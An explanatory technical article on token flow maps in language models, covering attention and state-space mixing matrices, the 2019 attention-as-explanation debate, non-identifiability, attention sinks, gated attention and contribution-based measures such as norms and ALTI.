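# Token flow maps in language models: building, measuring and checking them from attention and state-space mixing matrices

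## What a token flow map shows

A token flow map is a heatmap or graph that shows an estimate of how much information each position in a text passes to each other position inside a language model. Each position holds one token, which is a word or a fragment of a word, and the model estimates how probable each possible next token is. A good prediction often depends on a token some way back. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, give the example of "the key to the cabinets". The verb that follows should be singular because its subject is "key", and a model that relied on the nearer noun would get it wrong. Information about "key" has to reach the position where the model predicts the verb, and a token flow map is meant to show that movement.

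People want token flow maps for auditing and computer security. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) considers someone auditing an answer who needs to know which of the retrieved facts the model used. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a security problem in which a program gives a model untrusted text and must work out whether any of that text reached the output.

When a model processes a text, it computes tables with one number for every pair of positions. Colouring in such a table takes a few lines of code. Understanding what the numbers measure is harder and requires some knowledge of how the model computes them.

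### Inside a transformer

The standard architecture for language models is the transformer, introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original model). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its result to the vector at each position. This running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at a position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns the scores into probabilities.

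Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part consists of several heads, which work in parallel on the same stream. A head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors per position: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j is a score for that pair. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the head computes

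A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), with output AV,

where d is the length of a query or key vector. The softmax works on one row at a time. It exponentiates the scores in the row and divides each by the row's total, so that the results are non-negative and sum to one. The entry A_ij is the attention weight with which position i takes from position j, and row i of AV is therefore a weighted average of value vectors. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a workable range: if the components of a query and a key are independent with variance one, their dot product has variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the softmax into a region where its gradients are too small to learn from. Finally the head multiplies the average by an output matrix, W_O, and adds the product to the residual stream at position i.

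The causal mask stops a left-to-right model from using tokens it has not yet written. It sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes that position's weight exactly zero. The triangle above the diagonal is therefore empty in a heatmap with receiving positions as rows and source positions as columns.

In a standard transformer, attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. The matrix A multiplies from the left, so it combines rows, which represent positions, while the value and output matrices multiply from the right and act on each position's vector separately. The feed-forward network and the normalisation step that rescales the vectors also process every position separately and identically. Without attention, the vector at the last position would depend only on the last token. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer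 with no layers, which can only guess the next token from the current one ("Obama" after "Barack").

Xu and colleagues proved this point as a theorem and checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. An earlier position s can influence a head's output at position t in two ways, through its value and through its key, since a change to the key shifts the weights. Both terms of the derivative contain the attention weight from t to s as a factor. So if no chain of non-zero weights connects an input token to a position, a small change to the token has no first-order effect there. The theorem rules out few effects, because a softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero to a position that the mask allows. Unless a layer restricts attention to a window of recent tokens, every earlier token is connected to every later one. A map therefore has to estimate how much influence passes along each connection.

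### The form shared with state-space layers

Some newer models replace part or all of their attention with state-space layers, of which Mamba is the best-known design. Such a layer does not compare pairs of tokens. It moves along the sequence carrying a state of fixed size, updates the state at each token and computes its output from the state. No table of pairwise weights appears anywhere in the procedure, and yet one can write its result in the same form as attention:

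Y = MX.

Here X holds one input vector per position, Y holds one output vector per position, and M is the mixing matrix, whose entry (i, j) is the weight that position i gives to position j. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) made this view central to the study of state-space layers. *Hydra* (Hwang, Lahoti and colleagues, 2024) gave it a general definition that also covers FNet, a model that mixes tokens with a fixed Fourier-transform matrix. This definition lets the layer transform X before mixing. For an attention head, that step is the value projection, so M is the attention matrix A and the X in the formula is the value matrix V.

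Attention and state-space mixing matrices are both zero above the diagonal when their layers run from left to right, but only attention matrices are guaranteed to have non-negative entries and rows that sum to one. As Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) note in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, a state-space layer ordinarily applies its matrix M efficiently without forming it, so anyone who wants to inspect M must first unroll the update rule. In a hybrid model, which has layers of both kinds, a map of the attention layers alone omits the information that the state-space layers carry between positions.

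In both attention and Mamba, the model computes M from each input, so a token flow map describes one pass over one text. Most maps also simplify by treating the pattern A as fixed at the values it took in that pass. As *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) explains, freezing A makes the attention block completely linear, and its output splits into one share per source. In the running model, changing a token can change the weights as well as the vectors they multiply.

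### Stacked layers as a graph

A mixing matrix covers only one layer, but information may move between positions several times as it passes through the model. Token flow maps therefore usually use a layered graph with one node per token per layer. Node (ℓ, i) stands for position i after layer ℓ, and the nodes with ℓ = 0 are the input tokens. An edge runs from (ℓ − 1, j) to (ℓ, i) with the weight that layer ℓ's mixing matrix gives to the pair. The graph must also include the residual stream, which carries each position's vector to the next layer regardless of attention and so strengthens the edge from each position to itself. Each head has its own matrix, so Abnar and Zuidema, like Jin and colleagues, average over the heads in a layer to get one weight per edge.

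The graphs grow quickly. For one 207-token question that Jin and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 28 layers, the graph has about 6,000 nodes and 600,000 edges.

A much smaller case will do for most purposes. Take three tokens and two layers, and let both layers have the same mixing matrix A:

| Receiving position | from token 1 | from token 2 | from token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
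| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The last row shows that position 3's mixture is 50% token 1, 30% token 2 and 20% token 3. The first row puts all its weight on token 1 because the mask lets position 1 draw only from itself. The softmax makes each row sum to one but does not fix the column sums, which are 2.1 for the first column and 0.2 for the last.

With two layers, the graph has nine nodes and twelve edges (zero weights get no edge). Token 1 can reach position 3 at the top by three routes. It can stay at position 1 in the first layer and move to position 3 in the second, over edges of weight 1 and 0.5. It can go through position 2, over edges of weight 0.6 and 0.3. Or it can move to position 3 in the first layer and stay there in the second, over edges of weight 0.5 and 0.2. Attention rollout and attention flow, the two classic methods for whole models, use different rules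 to combine such routes into a single number.

### Three meanings of "flow"

A reader may take a dark cell at row 3, column 1 of a map to mean that position 3 gave token 1 a large weight, that token 1 added a lot to the vector at position 3, or that a different first token would have changed the model's output. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

The weight is an entry of the mixing matrix, so it is known exactly. The contribution is the vector that the destination token receives, which is the weight times the source token's vector after the value and output projections. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) points out that a head's output is a sum of these products, so a large weight on a very short vector adds very little. Suppose the projected vectors of the three tokens in the example have lengths 0.1, 1 and 4. Multiplying them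 by the weights in the last row (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) gives contributions of length 0.05, 0.3 and 0.8, so the token with the largest weight adds the least.

The effect is how the output changes when the source changes. It depends on all the computation that follows. Later layers may not use what a head has added, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons erase information from the residual stream. Xu and colleagues give an example in which a model's input contains two inserted pieces of text, a query and a delimiter. The model attends to both, but only the query determines the answer. They also prove that a token with a very small attention weight can determine the output.

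An experiment can separate the three. *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026) compares a "conflict" run of a model with a "supportive" one. The study first computes the vector that a chosen segment of the text adds to the residual stream at an early step of the answer. It then substitutes the supportive run's attention weights, value vectors, or both into the conflict run, and reports each partial effect as a percentage of the effect of substituting both.

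Most writing on the subject is less careful, and much of the disagreement over these maps comes from switching between the three meanings, which can happen within a single sentence. *Priming* (Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) defines the mixing matrix correctly but then describes each entry as how much one token "contributes" to another. That is true of the weight only if all the value vectors are about equally long and do not cancel. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) observes that analysts often implicitly treat a large share of attention as a sign of importance.

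The older dispute about whether attention "explains" a prediction has the same structure. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked whether attention weights agree with other measures of importance, and whether the prediction would have changed if the model had attended elsewhere. Both questions are about a weight's effect. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, report a stronger argument that attention cannot meet a causal definition of explanation, because nobody can alter it in a deep network without changing anything else. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) concludes that raw attention weights are insufficient evidence of causal importance. This finding is also about effects, so it is not an objection to a map captioned only as showing weights.

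### Three yardsticks

A map is faithful if its scores match what affects the output. Checking this requires something to compare the map with.

In a replacement test, the researcher swaps, blanks or removes one input token, runs the model again and takes the change in the output as that token's effect. Abnar and Zuidema replaced each token in turn with an "unknown word" token and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. Jin and colleagues replaced each chosen word with two random words of the same kind in turn and averaged the sizes of the two changes.

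The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to a token's input vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the model's sensitivity to that token. The gradient reflects an infinitesimal change to the vector, so it can differ a good deal from the effect of actually replacing the token, especially when the model is almost certain of its answer and the gradient of the answer's log-probability is close to zero.

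Spearman rank correlation measures how closely two lists of scores agree on the order of the same tokens. It ranges from 1 for identical orders, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for reversed orders. It depends only on the order of the scores, not their sizes. In the example above, the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the contribution lengths 0.05, 0.3 and 0.8 have a Spearman correlation of −1, which would stay the same if the last length were 800.

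## Raw attention weights, and why a heavily weighted token may not matter

The simplest token flow map is one head's unmodified attention matrix, with each cell coloured to show the weight the head used. Such a map can reliably show that a head usually attends to the previous token, or that it gives a verb's subject more weight than the nouns in between. Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust?*, observe that people still widely use attention weights to debug and analyse models. They describe a visualisation tool by Vig with three levels of detail: one head, the whole grid of layers and heads, and the query and key components behind a weight.

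People were already treating the dark cells as the reasons for a model's output before today's language models existed, and in 2019 researchers tested this practice on the models of the time.

### The debate of 2019

Most of those models were recurrent classifiers. A recurrent network such as an LSTM reads a text word by word, updating a hidden state at each step. A bidirectional one reads in both directions, so the vector it produces for each word also reflects the words around it. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and an output layer classifies the result. Each text therefore has one list of weights, whereas a transformer has a matrix of weights for every head in every layer.

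In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace tested classifiers of this kind on film reviews, tweets, news and hospital notes, along with models for answering questions and comparing sentences. They compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the output with the weights held fixed and the change in the output when the word was removed. For the comparison with gradients they used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The average correlation was 0.37 for IMDb film reviews and no higher than 0.13 for newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. The two comparison measures agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average, so noise in the measures is unlikely to fully explain the low correlations. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processed each word separately,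 the correlation with gradients on IMDb rose to about 0.65.

Jain and Wallace then altered the weights of trained models and left everything else unchanged. Shuffling the weights among the words often made little difference to the output, even when one word had held a large share of the weight. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the prediction within 0.01 of its original value. In one negative film review, the most weight fell on "waste" originally and on "was" after the substitution, and the model's score was 0.01 both times. When the model had classified a patient's notes as showing diabetes, however, moving the weights changed the prediction, probably because it depends on a few telltale words.

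Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested classifiers that sorted questions by topic and reviews by star rating. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Zeroing the largest weight nearly always moved the output more than zeroing a random one, which is evidence that attention weights reflect importance. But the difference in effect was often close to zero, even when the two weights were 0.4 apart. In the recurrent models with attention over sentences, zeroing the largest sentence weight left the decision unchanged in at least 84% of test documents on every dataset.

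Part of the reason may be that documents are repetitive. For example, a question about sport can mention sport in several sentences. Serrano and Smith therefore erased items one at a time, starting with the largest weight, until the decision flipped. They compared this order with one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order flipped the decision sooner on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. In models without an encoder, where each vector stood for a single word, the attention order generally did at least as well as the gradient order. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

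Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace had found but objected to the substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen those weights separately for each text, with no guarantee that any trained model would compute them. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a fair comparison requires a second model that makes the same predictions across a whole dataset using different weights. They trained such models with a loss that rewarded matching predictions and diverging attention. These models classified about as well as the originals, but for most datasets their weights could not move as far as Jain and Wallace's figures had suggested without disturbing the predictions.

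They also asked whether the classifiers needed attention at all. Forcing all weights to be equal lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles, so there was hardly any attention to explain. On the diabetes notes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Finally, they passed fixed weights to a simple classifier that sees each word without its neighbours, to find out whether the weights were any use outside the model that had learned them:

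| Weights given to the simple classifier | Diabetes | Anemia | SST (film reviews) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the rival model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped on all four tasks, while the rival's weights hurt performance on two and fell well short of the LSTM's on diabetes. Ordinary training evidently produces weights that contain information about which words are useful for the task, but this does not show that the LSTM itself relied on those words to the same degree. The reply also doesn't undo the shuffling result, because the two sides were largely answering different questions. If a prediction barely changes when the weights are rearranged, their arrangement had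 little effect on that prediction, whether or not any model would have produced the new arrangement.

According to *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a follow-up study found that attention weights agreed with importance measures and human judgement in tasks that compare two texts, but were not faithful in tasks with a single text.

### What carries over to transformers

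The numbers from 2019 do not apply to transformer language models. Serrano and Smith pointed out that they had not tested self-attention or multiple heads. A transformer has dozens of layers, and after a connection in one head is cut, information can still travel by many other routes, including the residual stream. Their test of flipped decisions is also too coarse for a language model, because the top prediction is one of thousands of possible next tokens and may change after almost any disturbance.

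The likely cause of this problem is also present in transformers. Attention weights matched importance best when each vector contained only its own word, and worst when a recurrent encoder had already mixed the words together. In a transformer, only the first layer resembles the better case, because every head from the second layer on works on vectors that earlier heads have mixed. In any head, changing the weights also has very little effect on the average if the vectors being averaged are similar.

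Two recent studies of language models found that average attention weights were a poor guide to behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined instructions not to use a particular word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the average weight on the forbidden word inside the instruction was 0.011 when the model later used the word and 0.012 when it did not. The weight on "Do not" was 0.006 either way. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of inserted text in 36 matched cases. The text that received the most attention had no effect on the model's behaviour, and the only text that had an effect ranked third in attention. However, both studies averaged over heads, which could hide a single decisive head, and the second looked at only one layer. The results are therefore stronger evidence against averaged maps than against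 attention weights in general.

### Different weights with the same output

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) adds a mathematical reason for caution. It proves that attention weights are not identifiable in long texts, meaning that the head's output does not determine them uniquely.

Let T be the matrix whose row j is the vector that token j would supply at full weight, after the value and output projections. With n tokens, T has n rows and the head's output is AT. Now take one row a of A and look for a change c, also a list of n numbers, that leaves the output as it was. Since (a + c)T must equal aT, the change has to satisfy

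cT = 0.

The vectors c that do this form the left null space of T. Each row of T is a value vector, whose length is the head dimension d_v, passed through a fixed matrix. The rows therefore span at most d_v dimensions, and the equation places at most d_v independent conditions on the n entries of c. The new weights must also sum to one, which adds the condition that the entries of c sum to zero. The weights can therefore change in at least n − d_v − 1 independent directions. They must also stay nonnegative, but a softmax makes every original weight positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions is allowed.

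A head of dimension 1 is enough to show the effect. Suppose three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The output is 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.7. Adding any multiple of (1, −2, 1) to the weights keeps their sum at 1, because its entries sum to zero, and leaves the output unchanged, because 1 − 4 + 3 = 0. Adding 0.1 times this change gives the weights 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and subtracting 0.15 times it from the original weights gives 0.35, 0.6 and 0.05. The output is 1.7 in both cases, even though the middle token's share of the attention differs between 10% and 60%.

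Brunner and colleagues worked with BERT, a transformer that reads in both directions and has a head dimension of 64. Under a causal mask, row i has only i weights, so the freedom to change them without affecting the head's output starts a little beyond position d_v, where d_v is the head dimension. With a head dimension of 128, the weights for a token at position 4,096 can change in at least 3,967 independent directions without affecting the output.

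They proposed effective attention as a remedy, which subtracts from each row its projection onto the null space of T, leaving only the part that affects the output. In the small example, the effective weights are about 0.12, 0.24 and 0.36. The order of the tokens is reversed because the effective weights also reflect the size of the values. These weights no longer sum to one, and in general some can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection that keeps each row a probability distribution. In BERT, raw and effective attention are identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens and differ more as texts grow longer.

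The proof is open to an objection like Wiegreffe and Pinter's. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that it largely ignores the dimension of the key vectors. A head computes its scores from queries and keys with a limited number of dimensions, so it cannot produce every pattern that the null space permits. The same work built variants of the encoder with more identifiable weights, and they classified texts equally well. The weights in a heatmap are read directly from the model, so none of this casts doubt on them. Non-identifiability means that two heatmaps can look very different even when their heads produced the same output.

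### Attention sinks

In BERT, raw and effective attention differ most clearly on the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Raw weights in the middle layers peak sharply on this token. Brunner and colleagues found that the peak vanishes in effective attention, so the weight on the separator had almost no influence on what the heads produced.

Left-to-right language models similarly give the first token a lot of attention. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named this an attention sink in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They averaged the attention of Llama-2-7B over 256 short sentences and found that, from the third layer up, heads throughout the model attended heavily to the first token. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 0.3 of the weight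 on average. By this measure, 99% of heads in the base version of LLaMA3-8B had a sink on ordinary text, and 91% still did on a random string of tokens. The dark first column in a map of such a model therefore carries almost no information about the text.

The softmax is at least partly the cause. It forces the weights in each row to sum to one, even when no token is useful to the head. For example, a head that links each closing bracket to its opening bracket has nothing useful to fetch at a position with no bracket, but it must still assign the full weight somewhere. Gu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters in which they replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each token separately without this constraint. No sinks appeared in those models.

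The first token is a convenient place for surplus attention because the causal mask lets every later position attend to it. Xiao and colleagues gave this explanation, and *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) supports it with a controlled experiment. In small attention networks trained on data with no position bias, sinks still formed on the first token under a causal mask. When the mask let every position attend to a block of opening tokens, the sinks spread over the whole block. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector at every layer is the same whatever follows and carries no information about the rest of the text.

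Gu and colleagues examined how the sink works in LLaMA3-8B. From an early layer onwards, the first token's vector in the residual stream is far longer than the others, with most of its length in a few components. After normalisation and projection, however, its keys and values are much shorter than average. It still gets high attention scores, despite its short keys, because they point in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries. Because its values are also short, a head can give the first token most of its weight and add almost nothing to the residual stream. Correcting each weight for the length of the vector it multiplies, as later methods do, removes most of the sink from the map.

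An alternative softmax proposed by Miller makes the purpose of the small values easier to see. It adds 1 to the denominator, so that the weight on token i becomes

e^(x_i) / (1 + Σ e^(x_j)),

where x_i is the token's score. The result is the same as adding a dummy token whose key and value are both zero, and the weights on the real tokens can now sum to less than one. Ordinary models seem to learn a rough version of this dummy and put it at the first position.

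The model still needs the sink. To save memory, Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B on a book with only the 1,024 most recent tokens available. Its perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse, was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing the original four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the model needed tokens in those positions, but their content hardly mattered. If the sink holds 0.9 of a head's weight, removing it makes every other weight ten times as large, and a head that had added almost nothing to the residual stream now adds a large vector.

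For the same arithmetic reason, deleting the first column of a map and rescaling the rows is misleading. Weights of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 become 0.6 and 0.4 on the two remaining tokens, so a head that was doing very little now appears active. Leaving the other weights unchanged avoids this.

### Gated attention

Newer architectures can give a head a more direct way to stay quiet. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the vector at the receiving position:

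Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW).

Here Y is the head's output before the output matrix W_O, X is the layer's normalised input, W is a learned matrix, σ is the sigmoid and ⊙ multiplies component by component. The gate can suppress a head's output at positions where it isn't useful, whatever the attention weights are. In a model with 15 billion parameters and no gate, 46.7% of attention went to the first token on average. With the gate, the average was 4.8%, and in one layer the share fell from 83% to 4%.

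Comparing several kinds of gate shows which features made the difference:

| Gate | Mean gate value | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% |
| On the head's output, one number per component | 0.116 | 4.8% |
| On the head's output, one number per head | 0.172 | 7.3% |
| On the head's output, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% |
| On the value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% |
| On the head's output, the same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% |
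| On the head's output, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 45.1% |

A gate removes the sink only if it can close almost completely, since one that cannot go below 0.5 leaves the sink almost intact. The gate must also be separate for each head and depend on the position that receives the information. This fits the view that sinks exist so that a head can add nothing to the output.

Earlier work had linked sinks to the first token's enormous vector in the residual stream, but this link is disputed. In the same experiment, gating the value vectors cut the largest activations from about 1,053 to 125 but left 29.7% of attention on the first token, so a sink does not need such extreme activations. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) provides similar evidence. The first token's vector reached a length of 3,600 in a normal GPT-2 model but stayed at about 300 to 500 in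 one without layer normalisation, where some preference for the first position may still have remained.

Gating stops the first column from dominating the map, but the weights in each row still sum to one even when the gate is almost closed, so a dark cell may represent a connection that contributes almost nothing. If each head has a single gate value g_i at position i, plotting g_i A_ij instead of A_ij corrects this. If the gate has a separate value for each component, no single factor is enough, and the map has to measure the gated vectors themselves. A lighter first column is also not evidence that one model uses its context better than another, since it may only mean that one of them has gates. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) covers gated attention among the architectural features of Qwen3.5, a recent model family.

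### Whether a position still stands for its token

Attention heatmaps usually label both axes with the input words at every layer. These labels are accurate at the input, but in later layers the vector at the position of the word "key" also contains whatever earlier layers have added. A head that attends to this position may therefore be retrieving information that came from other tokens.

Brunner and colleagues found that a token's vector deep in BERT usually still identifies that token, although most of what influences the vector comes from other tokens. They trained a linear map to turn each deep vector back into its input vector, then picked the nearest token in the same sentence. Even in the last layer, this found the right token 93% of the time. They also used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to each deep vector. The token's own share had a median of 30.6%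 after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token was the largest contributor at 30% of positions.

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, reached the harsher conclusion that attention patterns in deep layers cannot be read as stable relations between words. They had hoped to find heads that represent abstraction, such as one that links "Labradoodle" to "dog", but first tested the method's assumptions. They compared the vector at each position with the token's original embedding and found that the cosine similarity had dropped substantially by the middle layers. They then shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, and the resulting maps still looked linguistically structured.

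The similarity test does not fully support this conclusion, because a vector can turn away from its original direction and still contain everything needed to recover the token. Brunner and colleagues found that direct comparison with the input embeddings worked less and less well after the fourth layer, while the trained linear map continued to succeed. The perturbation test is more worrying for anyone who trusts a map because it looks sensible, since broken inputs produced sensible-looking maps too. But Abdelhalim and colleagues describe both results only in words, and "structured" is a judgement by eye. Counting how often people could tell maps of broken inputs from maps of intact ones would have made the case much stronger.

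The 93% figure may not hold for today's chat models either, because BERT was trained to fill in hidden words, which encourages it to keep information about the token at each position. A left-to-right model is trained to predict the next token instead. Mondal and Jagtap describe a comparison by Voita and colleagues, who found that such a model loses information about the input through its layers as it forms its prediction, whereas a model trained like BERT rebuilds the token's identity near the top layer. In deep layers of a left-to-right model, it is safer to label the axes with position numbers and treat the words as a reminder of which token each position started with.

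## Measuring what one token adds to another within a layer

The output of an attention block splits exactly into one vector per source token, so a map can show these vectors, called contributions, instead of attention weights. But each contribution has hundreds or thousands of components, and a heatmap cell holds a single number. Researchers have reduced the vector to a number in several ways, which can rank the same tokens very differently.

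### The exact split

Most current language models normalise each position's vector before attention reads it. Write x_j for the vector at position j, LN(x_j) for its normalised version and A^h_ij for the weight that position i gives to position j in head h. Vectors are columns here, so matrices stand to their left. Each head adds its output to the residual stream, and the attention block as a whole produces

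y_i = x_i + Σ_h W_O^h ( Σ_j A^h_ij W_V^h LN(x_j) ).

Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and then adding, so W_O^h can move inside the inner sum. The two sums can then change places. Collecting everything that comes from position j gives its contribution:

T_i(x_j) = Σ_h W_O^h A^h_ij W_V^h LN(x_j), plus x_i when j = i.

The contributions add up to y_i. If the projections include bias terms, the sum also includes a constant vector that belongs to no token. The split is exact for the attention weights the model computed in that pass.

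BERT normalises after the addition instead. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) showed in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* that the split is still possible, even though normalisation isn't linear. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's components, divides by their standard deviation s, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned offset β. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and every part is divided by the same s, which is computed from the complete vector. Each part u_j therefore becomes γ ⊙ (u_j − mean(u_j)) / s, and these parts add up to the normalised output minus β.

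The formula adds the heads' vectors before measuring the result, so it accounts for heads that cancel each other. Xu and colleagues point out that for any head, another could have the same attention pattern but the negative of its combined value-output projection. If two such heads each give a token a weight of 0.6, a map of averaged weights shows 0.6, even though the token's contributions through the two heads sum to zero.

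### The length of a contribution

The simplest score is the length of the contribution, which Kobayashi and colleagues proposed in 2020. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a projected value vector of length 0.05 scores 0.045, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2 scores 0.2.

They tested the idea on BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, with 992 passages from Wikipedia. For the tokens that attract surplus attention, larger weights tended to go with shorter projected vectors, so the two factors tended to offset each other. The Spearman correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator token, −0.34 for BERT's opening token and −0.25 for commas and full stops. For all other tokens it was −0.06, so the weight barely predicted the vector's length.

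The lengths also depended on how common a word was. The study ranked words from most to least frequent and found a correlation of 0.75 between a word's rank and the average length of its projected vector, but only 0.06 between rank and average weight. BERT evidently limits the influence of very common words mainly by giving them short vectors, an effect that a map of weights cannot show.

A second experiment used a German-to-English translation model. The part of the model that writes the English attends to the German words, and a good map should link each English word to its German counterpart. The study paired each English word with its highest-scoring German word and compared the pairs with alignments made by people. In the best layer, the alignment error rate was 29.8 with weights and 25.0 with lengths, averaged over five training runs. A widely used alignment program, fast_align, had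 an error rate of 28.4. Averaged over all layers, the rates were much worse, at 68.5 for weights and 60.4 for lengths. Agreement with human alignments is only indirect evidence of faithfulness, since a model might translate a word correctly without relying mainly on its counterpart.

### How much a position keeps

The 2020 measure covered only what attention adds. In 2021, Kobayashi and colleagues included the residual stream and the normalisation, and asked how much of a block's output comes from other positions. Their mixing ratio is

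r_i = ‖Σ_{j≠i} T_i(x_j)‖ / (‖Σ_{j≠i} T_i(x_j)‖ + ‖T_i(x_i)‖),

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. A ratio of zero means that the position took nothing from its context. The average depends heavily on which parts of the block the measure includes:

| What the measure includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Lengths, without the residual stream | 85.2% | 84.4% |
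| Weights, with the residual stream assumed to count for half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Lengths, with the residual stream | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Lengths, with the residual stream and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

In BERT and its close relative RoBERTa, the vector already in the residual stream is much longer than what attention adds to it, and normalisation reduces the share from other positions a little further. Attention rollout assumes the half-and-half split in the third row, which overstates the mixing here by a factor of more than two. The ratio varied widely, from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-base. Models with fewer layers mixed more in each layer, with an average of 37% in BERT-tiny and 15% in BERT-large.

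Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, object that the ratio counts everything in the residual stream as the position's own, although earlier layers have already mixed other tokens into it. This is a fair point about how to interpret the ratio, which measures only the new mixing in one layer. If each of BERT-base's 12 layers kept 81.2% of what it received, about 8% of the original would remain after the last layer. The calculation is rough, since vector lengths are not true shares, but it shows that light mixing in each layer can add up to heavy mixing overall.

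Adding the residual stream to a heatmap changes only the diagonal, because x_i enters only position i's contribution to itself. The diagonal becomes very dark, and the other cells keep their order. The measured ratios may not hold for current left-to-right models, because they come from models that were trained to fill in hidden words and that normalise after the addition.

### Contributions that cancel

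A contribution's length doesn't indicate its direction, so a map of lengths cannot show how much of each contribution remains in the sum or which contributions point against it. Suppose that "key", "to" and "cabinets" contribute (2, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1) to a later position, ignoring that position's own vector. The sum is (1, 1). The lengths are 2, 1 and 1, so "to" scores as much as "cabinets", although it only cancels half of what "key" contributes. The lengths add up to 4, but the length of the sum is only about 1.41.

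Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, gave two reasons to expect such problems in practice. First, the output vectors of BERT's attention blocks point in similar directions, but the directions of the contributions that make them up vary much more and are almost random in the first layers. Second, a few components have unusually large values, which can dominate the score because Euclidean length squares each component.

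Their method, ALTI, measures how much closer a contribution comes to the block's output than the zero vector does. It uses the Manhattan distance, written ‖·‖₁, which adds up the absolute differences between components:

c_ij = max(0, ‖y_i‖₁ − ‖y_i − T_i(x_j)‖₁), divided by the total for all sources.

Here ‖y_i‖₁ is the distance from zero to the output, which is 2 in the example. The distance between each contribution and the output is 2 for "key", 3 for "to" and 1 for "cabinets". Subtracting these distances from 2 gives 0, −1 and 1. ALTI replaces the negative value with zero, so "cabinets" receives the whole score.

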